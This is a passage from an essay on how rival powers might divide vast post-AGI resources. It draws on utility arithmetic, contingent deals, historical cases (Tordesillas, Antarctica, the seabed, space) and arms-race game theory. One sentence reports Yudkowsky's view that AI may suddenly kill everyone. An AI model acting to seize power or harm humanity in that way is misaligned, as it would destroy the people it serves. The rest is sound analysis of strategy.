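Now suppose B thinks AI might multiply the total by a thousand, and that without a deal one power would then take everything. B gives itself a 20% chance of being that power. In that future, the deal guarantees B 20,000 units, while a logarithmic power would value the gamble at only 10 units. A logarithmic B should accept A's offer if it thinks the chance of explosive growth is more than about 8%. A linear B should refuse however likely it thinks explosive growth is, because even in that future the gamble is worth as much to it as the guarantee.

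The deal therefore requires B only to take explosive growth seriously, not to expect it, though a government that listened to most experts might not do even that. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but forecast American growth of just 2.5% a year. Forecasts from government agencies and the private sector are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, included 69 leading economists and 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy.

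Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. Economists would find that remarkable, but it is still far slower than doubling every year.

Individual forecasts vary much more than these medians. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year to world growth, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Here is what the different rates would mean if they lasted.

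| Annual growth | Source | Growth over 20 years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07% | Historical trend, world | 1.5 times | 337 years |
| 2.19% | Acemoglu, world | 1.5 times | 319 years |
| 2.5% | Median in the survey, United States | 1.6 times | 280 years |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 190 times | 26 years |

Some people who expect powerful AI do not expect a long economic boom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, has said he mainly expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Someone with that view would care about stopping the AI race and have little interest in shares of the galaxy.

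Experts disagree about the technology as well as its economic effects. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30%. By September 2026 OpenAI had claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. According to the same review, experts' answers change substantially with the wording of the question, and nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI. A government could therefore find a respectable forecast to support almost any bargaining position.

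### People who see one side's gain as another's loss

Some people would distrust A's offer even if they accepted the forecast, because they believe that one group usually gains at another's expense. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva measured this belief by surveying about 20,400 Americans for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2023). The belief cut across party lines. People who held it more strongly were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, but also tighter limits on immigration.

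Family history helped to predict who thought in zero-sum terms. People tended to be less zero-sum in their thinking if their families had become better off or had immigrated to the United States, and more so if their ancestors had been enslaved. In data from many countries, people who had grown up during faster economic growth were also less inclined to zero-sum thinking.

These are correlations, and the questions were about groups within a society, not great powers. But they suggest that people judge whether wealth can grow for everyone partly from their own and their families' experience, and nobody has experienced growth of 30% a year. Voters who grew up in a stagnant economy may see an offer of 20% of vast future resources as a demand to give up the other 80%.

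### Deals that depend on the total

B objected to A's offer because B would lose heavily if growth turned out to be ordinary. A contingent deal removes this objection. B would keep its present share while growth was ordinary, and the 20% guarantee would start only if world output passed, say, ten times its present level. B loses nothing under this deal if growth stays ordinary, so if B has logarithmic utility, it should sign even if it thinks explosive growth has only a one-in-a-thousand chance.

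Different attitudes to risk can also make contingent deals attractive. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the total turns out large and 10 if it turns out small, with equal probability. Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she agrees to give him 8 if it is small. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66. It also makes Bob's prospects as valuable to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from about 32. A power with linear utility and one with satiable preferences could insure each other in the same way.

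Contingent deals need a trigger that both sides can check. World output is a poor trigger because GDP can be misleading, and a power that would have to pay might hide its growth or move its factories somewhere hard to inspect. Energy captured in space might be easier to see from a distance.

A sceptic may also accept too little for its claim on future resources. If B is convinced that explosive growth is a fantasy, it will give up that claim for a small trade concession today, and regret this if it is wrong. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

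### Agreeing in stages

Powers that cannot agree on everything could first agree on the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years and promise to negotiate the rest later. Forethought notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them. If bargaining is a contest of patience, as Fearon describes it, the powers would probably also sign a short deal sooner, since less would depend on its terms.

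This approach is weak because the next round of talks will reflect the balance of power at that time. Each side may spend the 20 years preparing for those talks, and a side that expects to be weaker by then may prefer to fight at once. Fearon explains preventive wars this way. A rising power would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, but it cannot bind itself to that promise.

Suppose that rivals A and B have 100 units at stake now and will have another 10,000 at stake in 20 years. B has a 50% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 10% chance by then, and a war at either time would destroy a tenth of what was being fought over. If B fights today for everything, it can expect 45% of 10,100 units, or 4,545. If it waits, it can expect at most 1,000, because A can offer no more than the first 100 units now and later need offer only 900, which is what B could expect from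 fighting then. B therefore attacks today if it values every additional unit equally. If B's values are satiable and it can safely keep the first 100 units, it has no reason to attack.

### Agreeing early

The alternative is to settle the whole division now, while nobody knows who will win. Forethought argues that the surplus, meaning what is left of the total once each side has enough to make a deal as good as its gamble on winning, can be expected to shrink over time. Both powers already base their estimate of A's chances on everything they know, so they can't expect new information to move it in any particular direction. But the surplus is largest when the odds are even, and it falls faster and faster as they become lopsided. So if the odds are equally likely to move a given distance towards even or away from it, the possible loss of surplus is larger than the possible gain.

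Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning. The surplus in Moorhouse's model is then 8,409 of the 10,000 units. Next year's news is equally likely to raise A's chance to 95% or lower it to 65%. At 95% the surplus falls to 3,689, and at 65% it rises to 9,577. The average is 6,633, about a fifth less than today's surplus.

The surplus falls mostly because the leader will insist on more; there are still 10,000 units to divide. If the powers were sure to make a deal next year and split that year's surplus equally, A would value waiting as much as a guaranteed 6,503 units today, and B as much as 2,981. Signing now would therefore gain them 516 units between them, which is worth having but far less than the fall in the surplus suggests. Waiting is much more dangerous if one side wins outright before they sign anything.

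In this example, B has the most to lose from delay. If the powers always split the surplus equally, A does better on average by holding out. To get A to sign, B would have to offer it more than an equal share of today's surplus, and B would still benefit from doing so.

Early deals may also be fairer. Forethought compares them to choices behind a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which John Harsanyi and John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Two powers that cannot tell which of them will win have a selfish reason to treat the loser well. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each power already knows its own size and may know that it is ahead. Countries with no AI project can be fairly sure that they won't win, so the leaders have no selfish reason to look after them in a deal.

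The main objection is that people would be making some of the most important decisions in history before they understood them. Societies do not let children take on debt or sign long contracts, because children may not grasp what they are giving up. Similarly, a government that signed away most of the galaxy today might later learn that it had misjudged what the resources could do, or that it would always value having more of them. Even someone who thought a deal wise at the time could later realize that the reasoning behind it was bad, which is worse than losing a fair bet.

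Forethought suggests several safeguards for deals between individuals. A law could cap the share of future resources that anyone may stake at, say, 10%, or let a judge cancel a deal that was plainly foolish when the parties made it. The parties could also agree in advance to let a future AI system decide whether the deal was plainly foolish. Sovereign powers have no judge above them, so a cap is the most practical of these safeguards for A and B. They could divide a tenth of the reachable stars now and leave the rest alone until they know more. That would limit the damage from a bad decision, but the eventual winner could still take the undivided stars.

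Early deals are also as hard to enforce as any other promise to share. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises once the balance of power shifted.

Waiting for better understanding could make a deal harder to reach, because the evidence that would convince a sceptic that explosive growth is coming, such as factories that double every few months, would probably also show who was ahead. By the time both powers accepted how large future resources would be, the leader might have little reason to share them. Contingent deals are the best available answer, since a government can sign one while it still thinks the condition will never be met.

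## How newly reachable territory was divided in the past

Governments have sometimes had to settle who could use a place before anyone knew what it was worth. Spain and Portugal did so in the Atlantic in 1494, and modern states have done so in Antarctica, on the deep seabed and in outer space. If abundance makes powers restrain themselves, they should have held back most where they believed there was most to share. If they hold back only because taking something is unprofitable, their restraint should weaken once it becomes profitable.

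### Spain and Portugal divide an unmapped ocean

Columbus came home in March 1493 believing he had reached Asia. That year Pope Alexander VI granted Castile the newly discovered lands beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands, except where a Christian prince already ruled. Portugal protested, for reasons still in dispute, according to *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)*. Spain could bargain with the possible riches of the new lands and Portugal with its stronger navy, as World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* points out.

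In June 1494 Castile and Portugal agreed to move the line dividing their claims 270 leagues further west. Castile would get any non-Christian land west of the line, and Portugal any land east of it. In *The treaty of Tordesillas* the rulers said they were acting "for the sake of peace and concord".

Castile and Portugal had no map of the territory they were dividing and no way of finding the dividing line at sea. Its position depended on the size of the Earth, which nobody knew accurately, and on the length of a league. According to Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, the Castilians argued for a league of 4.18 kilometres. Measuring 370 such leagues west from the westernmost Cape Verde island would put the line at about 40° west. Modern accounts usually put it at about 46½° west, some 700 kilometres further west, which gives Portugal much more of Brazil.

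The two crowns quarrelled most seriously after both reached the Moluccas, in what is now Indonesia, where a few small islands were the only place cloves grew. The Portuguese arrived from the west in 1512, and the survivors of Magellan's Spanish fleet from the east in 1521. Both sides now assumed that the line continued around the globe, so moving it west in the Atlantic gave Portugal more of Brazil but less of Asia. This reversed their interests, and at a conference in 1524 the Portuguese wanted to measure from the easternmost Cape Verde islands and the Spanish from the westernmost.

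By modern measurements, the Moluccas lay about six degrees inside Portugal's half, but nobody could prove it then. The conference failed, and Spanish and Portuguese forces fought on the islands. In 1529 the Spanish king, Charles V, who needed money for his wars in Europe, sold his claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats. Spain later colonised the Philippines, although they lay on Portugal's side of the new line.

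Nobody consulted the people who lived in the divided lands. Other European rulers refused to recognise the line, and King Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that left him out. MyHistorian's *Treaty of Tordesillas* dates the line's decline to the growth of these rulers' own colonies after 1600. The Dutch took most of the spice islands by force. In 1621 they killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade. They later paid local rulers to destroy clove trees on islands they could not guard, to keep cloves scarce and the price high.

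This division involved no restraint, since both powers immediately began seizing land on their own side. They mostly kept the peace with each other because Portugal wanted the route around Africa and Spain wanted the lands to the west. That arrangement resembles the bargain between a satiable and a linear power, but it broke down over a small, scarce good that both Portugal and Spain wanted.

### Antarctica

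By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. Geologists knew the continent had coal and iron, but nobody had found a deposit worth mining.

In 1959 these nine states and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty. They banned military bases in Antarctica and let each party inspect the others' stations at any time. Under the treaty, no state gives up its claim or recognises anyone else's, no state can make a new claim, and nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Building more stations therefore gains a country no more land, so there is no reason to hurry. Two powers could apply the same rule to asteroids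 by agreeing that landing machines on an asteroid creates no right to it.

The negotiators left minerals out of the treaty, since an argument over them might have prevented any agreement. They also allowed for a review after 30 years.

Antarctic minerals began to look more valuable in 1973, when a drilling ship found traces of gas under the Ross Sea and oil prices rose steeply. The Antarctic Treaty's members responded by writing rules for mining, and in 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed it under strict conditions. The convention could not take effect without the states that claimed territory, and two of them, Australia and France, refused to sign in 1989. A supply ship had just spilled fuel off the Antarctic coast, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled far more oil in Alaska. Australia also objected that the convention did not guarantee it royalties from mining in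 the territory it claimed. Oil prices had collapsed in 1986, so governments gave up little immediate income by dropping the plan.

In 1991 the members of the Antarctic Treaty banned all mining in Antarctica. The ban has no end date, but from 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review it. Lifting it would require binding rules for mining and ratification by three quarters of the voting members, including every state that had a vote in 1991, so any one of those states could block the change. The United States insisted on a clause that lets a state withdraw if a conference votes to lift the ban and the change has not taken effect within three years.

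Poorer countries complained that a small club was running Antarctica. In the 1980s, Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations to treat the continent as the common property of mankind. The club responded partly by giving votes to its most powerful potential opponents, India, Brazil and China, between 1983 and 1985.

Resource abundance explains little of this restraint. Governments prepared to mine the minerals when they looked valuable, and agreed to a ban only after prices had fallen and voters had begun to care about the wilderness. The frozen territorial claims also helped, since few companies would invest billions in a mine on land that three governments claimed. Still, the members gave up the right to mine for at least half a century without knowing what it would be worth, which is more than they would have given up for short-term profit alone.

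### The deep seabed

By contrast, governments thought they knew that the seabed held plenty of metal. Potato-shaped lumps of metal called nodules cover about a fifth of the Pacific floor. In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the United Nations to place the deep seabed under international control. His speech, in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), cited the mining engineer John Mero's estimates of how long the metals would last at the 1960 rate of world consumption.

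| Metal | In Pacific nodules | In known reserves on land |
|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 400,000 years | 100 years |
| Cobalt | 200,000 years | 40 years |
| Nickel | 150,000 years | 100 years |
| Copper | 6,000 years | 40 years |

Pardo added that several of these metals were collecting in new nodules faster than people consumed them. He still expected governments to race for the seabed. A country with its own supply would not depend on imports in peace or war, and its companies would not have to negotiate with unsympathetic foreign governments. Good military sites, unlike manganese, were scarce. Pardo also expected the major powers to compete for undersea mountain ranges, where they could install missile defences. Tracking devices on the ocean floor could find enemy submarines.

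He also thought that abundance would hurt some countries, because unlimited mining of the nodules would hold down the price of metals that several countries relied on for export income. Those countries therefore had a reason to oppose mining, or at least to want a say in its pace.

States had already taken the part of the seabed they could use. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the American continental shelf, the shallow ledge around the coast, and other governments soon made their own claims. By Pardo's figures, American offshore oil production rose from 25 million barrels in 1947 to 240 million in 1965. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea let coastal states keep the resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, and further out in some places. Only the seabed beyond that became the "common heritage" of mankind.

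No state can claim any part of this part of the seabed, and the International Seabed Authority controls mining there for everyone's benefit (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). This gave developing countries a say in an industry that only rich countries could afford to start. The United States refused to sign. In his *Statement on United States Actions Concerning the Conference* (1982), Reagan objected that American companies would have to share their technology and had no assured right to mine, and that other countries could change the rules without American consent. The text had passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but he pointed out that the countries that had not voted for it produced more than 60% of the world's output.

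Reagan also conceded that demand did not yet justify mining the deep seabed. Miners kept finding more metal on land, and the copper there that was supposed to last 40 years has still not run out. Of the four cases, this is probably the closest to an example of abundance preventing conflict. Countries could leave the seabed nodules alone because they could buy the same metals more cheaply elsewhere.

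By 1994 most industrial countries were still outside the convention, which was about to enter into force without them. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) removed most of what Reagan had objected to. It abolished the limits on production, the compulsory transfer of technology and the conference that could have rewritten the rules. It also released governments from having to finance a mine for the Authority's own company, and reserved a council seat for the world's largest economy, if that country joined. A note to the published text gives the vote as 121 to none, with seven abstentions. Developing countries probably found these concessions easier to make because there was still no mining income to give up.

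The United States did not ratify the convention even then, and it is now preparing to mine without the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Mexico and Hawaii, companies have since sought or obtained American rights to an area about half the size of the 1.23 million square kilometres under contract with the Authority, according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. American officials regard mining there as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, but the Authority's secretary-general says it would violate international law.

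The leading applicant, The Metals Company, wants to mine 65,000 square kilometres. Its own subsidiaries are exploring some of this area under contracts with the Authority, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Other applicants' areas overlap with one another. So companies can want the same patch even on a seabed covered with nodules, presumably because a surveyed patch is worth more than an unknown one. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company expected a decision on its permit by mid-December.

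The Authority has still not finished its rules for mining. Its contractors have been spending less on exploration than they planned and blame the missing rules. Forty-six countries want a pause, mainly because scientists know so little about how mining would affect life on the ocean floor. In July 2026 the Authority's members agreed to keep working on a possible request for an international tribunal's opinion on the legal implications of deep-sea mining (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

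Nobody is mining the deep seabed commercially yet, and the right to look for minerals there seems to be worth little at present. In November 2026 the American government auctioned exploration rights in its own waters off American Samoa, outside the Authority's control. Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) reports that two companies attended and one bid $6 million for more than 31 million acres.

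For more than 40 years, restraint on the deep seabed lasted mainly because mining it was expensive and metals from land were cheap. It is weakening now because American officials want a supply of critical minerals that does not depend on other countries, which is one of the reasons Pardo gave. They would want this even if the nodules could supply the world for 100,000 years.

### Outer space

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1967 Outer Space Treaty while both were trying to land people on the Moon and neither knew who would get there first. The treaty forbids any state to appropriate the Moon or another celestial body by any means, including claiming or occupying it. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Each power gave up the chance to own the Moon in return for its rival doing the same, which is roughly the kind of early deal that Forethought recommends. But neither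 had any profitable use for the Moon, and both had good military reasons to keep the other from basing weapons in space.

The treaty does not settle whether someone who digs up minerals can own them. Countries without space programmes had little influence over the outcome, and many wanted a share of any future mining. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would make the resources of the Moon, and of the rest of the Solar System beyond Earth, the common heritage of mankind. It requires its parties to set up an international system for mining when mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 states belong to it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024.

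Several governments have instead passed laws that let companies own whatever they extract in space, starting with the United States in 2015 and followed by Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. Supporters compare this with fishing, where a trawler's crew own their catch without owning the sea. But ice on the Moon doesn't replenish itself as fish do, so a company that removes all the ice from a crater may have taken the only thing there that anyone wanted.

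The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners launched in 2020, apply the same view of ownership to the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory, and that operators can announce "safety zones" around their equipment where others should avoid interfering. Critics worry that these zones could amount to ownership at the few sites near the Moon's poles with both ice and steady sunlight. By May 2026, 67 states had signed, according to NASA (2026), and SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* reports three more since. The accords are not legally binding on signatories or, as New Space Economy notes, on anyone else. China and Russia have not signed and plan a lunar base of their own.

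Nobody sells minerals from space yet, and all the Moon rock ever brought back weighs less than half a tonne. States have already argued over something scarcer, the orbit above the equator where a satellite stays over one spot on the ground. In 1976 Colombia, Kenya, Indonesia and several other equatorial countries claimed the parts of this orbit above their territory. Other governments rejected the claims, and countries now coordinate satellite positions and radio frequencies through a United Nations agency.

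The ban on claiming territory in space has held for almost 60 years, but no one could have made money by breaking it in that time. The superpowers agreed to it more because reaching space was expensive and they feared each other than because they believed space held enough for both.

### How little four cases can prove

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and in all four, governments reached an agreement. Other cases would give a different impression. In the 1880s, for example, European powers divided most of Africa, much of which they had never mapped. They mostly avoided fighting one another, but they conquered the people who lived there.

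The modern cases are also not independent. All three agreements took shape during the Cold War, under the influence of the same two nuclear powers, and diplomats copied ideas from one to the next. Pardo cited the Outer Space Treaty as a model for the seabed. It may be better to count the four cases as two, one from the fifteenth century and one from the twentieth.

The possible causes are also hard to separate. Each of the modern agreements dealt with resources that were expensive to reach and worth little at the time, so low value could explain the restraint even if abundance helped. The sharpest comparison is between the continental shelf and the deep seabed. In the same decades, the same governments claimed the shelf, which they could drill, and declared the seabed beyond it common property. This suggests that the cost of access mattered a great deal. But the shelf, unlike the deep seabed,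 also has an obvious owner in the adjacent country, and that difference may explain part of the result.

None of these cases fully tests the argument from abundance, which concerns powers that can each count on more than they can use. The nodules might have supplied the world with manganese for 400,000 years, but they were never likely to make every government rich, and no government could have dominated the others by collecting them first. In space, self-replicating machines could make vast resources easy to take and give a decisive advantage to whoever took them. The Antarctic and space treaties have never had to withstand that combination. The most relevant evidence may be whether the Authority's ban on national claims survives once someone can mine the seabed at a profit.

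## Not knowing whether a rival can be satisfied

A power that would be satisfied with half the Solar System may still try to seize all of it if it can't tell whether its rival would be satisfied with the other half. Treaties reduce this uncertainty only a little. Inspectors in Antarctica can check a rival's station for weapons, but they can't find out what the rival government will want once the continent is worth mining.

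### The security dilemma

Governments find it hard to make themselves safe without frightening others, because most weapons that protect one country can also threaten another. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany began to build a powerful navy too, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because the German navy was aimed at Britain but the British navy already threatened Germany's colonies and trade.

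In a security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The other states respond in kind, and governments that only want to keep what they have can end up in an arms race or a war. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats this spiral as one that rational states can fall into, not just confused ones.

Glaser and the political scientist Andrew Kydd distinguish between states by motive. A security-seeking state competes because it is afraid and would stop if it felt safe, while an expansionist state would keep competing. A power with satiable values will usually be a security seeker, but its rival can see only its rockets and has to guess its motive.

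Guessing wrong about a rival is dangerous in both directions. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. Jervis criticizes this reasoning because a government that assumes everyone knows its arms are defensive will take any objection as proof of hostile plans. The British made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. They treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances who would settle down once Britain addressed them, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

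### When a contented power grabs first

Suppose A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or grab everything it can. The table shows what each outcome is worth to A, on a scale where keeping its share in peace is worth 1 and losing everything is worth 0.

| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1 | 0 |
| A grabs | $g$ | $m$ |

If A is satiable, its share already gives it almost everything it wants, so keeping that share and grabbing successfully are both worth about 1. If a grab has a 10% chance of failing and leaving A with nothing, $g$ is 0.9. If both sides grab, $m=0.4$ means that A has a 40% chance of coming out of the scramble with what it needs.

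Let $q$ be the chance, in A's view, that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth $q$ to A, and grabbing is worth $qg+(1-q)m$. A should hold back only if

$$q\ge\frac{m}{1-g+m}.$$

With these numbers, A has to be at least 80% sure that B can be satisfied before it holds back. If A is only 75% sure, holding back is worth 0.75 and grabbing is worth 0.775, so A grabs everything to protect what it already has, even though it has no use for what it grabs.

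If a grab would fail only 1% of the time, $g$ rises to 0.99 and A has to be 98% sure. The safer it is to strike first, the more A must trust B in order to hold back. In the earlier arithmetic, the actor with bounded utility looked extremely peaceful because it was sure of its share whatever it did. Here it keeps its share only if B lets it, and more abundance does not help, because A already values its share about as much as the whole.

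An expansionist is an actor for whom $g$ is greater than 1. If A has linear values, the whole is worth twice as much to it as half, so a grab that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 1.8 times as much as half. A would then not hold back, however much it trusted its rival, unless scruples or the prospect of punishment lowered $g$.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it was an island and could stop an aggressor after he had shown his intentions. Austria could not safely wait, because it had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would stir up its own people. Its chancellor, Metternich, therefore claimed that great powers had a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states, such as those in Italy. In the game, suppose good defences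 would let a power that held back keep a share worth 0.3 to it even if its rival grabbed the rest. A then needs to be only 50% sure of B instead of 80%. If A would keep 0.4 or more, it can hold back however little it trusts B.

A merciful winner does not have the same effect. Suppose the winner gives every loser something worth 0.3, including those who tried to grab and failed. This improves A's prospects both after a failed grab and after being robbed, so the trust it needs stays at exactly 80%. Mercy would reduce the trust A needs only if the winner reserved it for powers that had held back.

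Planners may also overlook mutual restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum on railways to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

If A and B both know that they are both satiable, they can simply agree on mutual restraint, which each prefers to any other outcome. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which it calls a trust dilemma, and that states will race only if they expect others to. It assumes that states put survival first and don't seek to expand. That may be true of both great powers, but neither can be sure about the other.

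### How a small doubt spreads

Even if A is almost certain that B can be satisfied, A may worry that B doubts A, or that B thinks A doubts B. The economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

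Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, built a model of this reasoning. Two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. A government that stays unarmed while the other builds loses $d$. One that builds while the other doesn't gains a small advantage, $\mu$. Building costs $c$, which varies from one government to another and which only the government itself knows, because it depends on such things as what else its leader wants to spend money on. If the other side has a probability $p$ of building, a government should build when

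$$c\le(1-p)\,\mu+p\,d.$$

A government whose cost is below $\mu$ will build whatever the other does. All the rest would prefer that nobody built.

Suppose a government loses 12 if it is caught unarmed, gains 0.1 if it alone is armed, and has a cost of building that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. One government in a hundred will then build whatever its rival does. A 1% chance of meeting such a rival leads governments with costs below about 0.22 to build in self-defence, which raises the proportion that build to 2.2%. The greater risk then leads governments with slightly higher costs to build, and so on.

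| Round of reasoning | Governments that build |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 15 | 80% |
| 17 | 100% |

Governments go through all of this reasoning before any of them has built anything. An arms race is then certain, even though 99% of governments wanted to avoid one.

The fear keeps spreading only if each government it reaches is followed by another that is just slightly more reluctant to build. If the other 99% of governments all had costs above 5, a 1% chance of meeting a committed builder would not persuade any of them to build, and the fear would spread no further. Baliga and Sjöström show that the fear is sure to reach every government if, for every cost $c$, the proportion of governments with a cost below $c$ is at least $c/d$.

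A power's reluctance to grab plays a similar part in the earlier game. A satiable power is reluctant mostly because the grab might fail. If new technology makes grabbing nearly safe, many satiable powers will be close to indifferent between grabbing and holding back, and a small doubt about whether a rival can be satisfied could lead them to grab.

Encouragingly, only one side has to be transparent. Suppose everybody knows that B's cost is 5. B then has to fear only the 1% of rivals that are committed, which isn't enough to make it build. A knows this, so unless A is itself committed, it has no reason to build either.

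### When talk helps

Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so reassuring words might seem useless. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that everyone would still arm under the simplest kind of honesty, in which each government's words reveal whether it is tough or peaceful.

They also find that the most aggressive and the most peaceful governments can both speak softly while those in between speak harshly. If both sides speak harshly, neither builds weapons, because each has shown that it is not among the most aggressive. If one speaks harshly and the other softly, both build. If both speak softly, the peaceful ones hold back and the aggressive ones build. A government in the middle accepts the extra arms races because it cares most about not holding back while its rival builds, and if it speaks harshly, it can predict from the rival's words exactly what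 the rival will do.

This prevents the panic by breaking the chain of slightly more reluctant governments. Once the governments in the middle have identified themselves, a peaceful government that receives a conciliatory message knows that its rival is either peaceful too or very aggressive. If very aggressive governments are rare, it can take the risk of restraint.

With the numbers used above, about 80% of governments count as peaceful, 15% as very aggressive and 5% as in between. Neither side builds in about 63% of pairings, compared with none when they could not talk. If only one government in 10,000 were committed to building, instead of one in 100, neither side would build in about 95% of pairings. These results assume that the governments settle on this pattern, but they might instead ignore each other's words or settle on another pattern in which restraint succeeds only about half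 the time.

The drawback is that peaceful governments sometimes trust the wrong rival. In about 24% of pairings, one side arms alone. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk cannot prevent arms races without allowing some of these betrayals, because a committed aggressor will never reveal itself. They cite the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler promised to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British fleet. The British knew they might be wrong about him but thought the risk was worth taking.

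Trusting a rival is much riskier if the rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage by betraying that trust. If being caught unarmed meant a loss of 100 instead of 12, and one government in 100 was committed to building, the pattern would collapse, because peaceful governments could no longer risk believing peaceful assurances. Baliga and Sjöström also warn that their result doesn't apply to starting a war when both sides see a large advantage in striking first. Talk can't help if an ordinary government would attack even a rival it expected to hold back.

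A state that fears its rival will fight may back down rather than become more aggressive. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that aggression on one side encourages it on the other when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and discourages it otherwise. Nuclear powers that threaten each other's cities are mostly in the second, safer situation. Rivals racing to land machines on empty asteroids may not be, since the race destroys nothing at first and the early arrivals grow fastest.

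### Kydd's account of trust

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals, provided that they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Kydd uses "trust" to mean the probability a state gives to its rival being the kind that would return cooperation instead of exploiting it. He disagrees with political scientists known as offensive realists, who think that states can almost never learn each other's intentions and must assume the worst.

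Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of his model with these payoffs.

| Outcome | Security seeker | Expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other side | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| The other side exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Security seekers and expansionists lose equally from being exploited, but only expansionists would rather exploit a partner than cooperate. In a single round, a security seeker should cooperate if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival is also a security seeker, and compete otherwise.

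Suppose there are two rounds, and the first has smaller stakes. A security seeker can cooperate in the first round to show that it seeks only security, then cooperate in the second if its rival did the same. But if the first-round stakes are too small, an expansionist will also cooperate, so that it can exploit its rival when more is at stake. If they are too large, a security seeker will not risk cooperating in the first round. Solving the game for these payoffs gives the following ranges.

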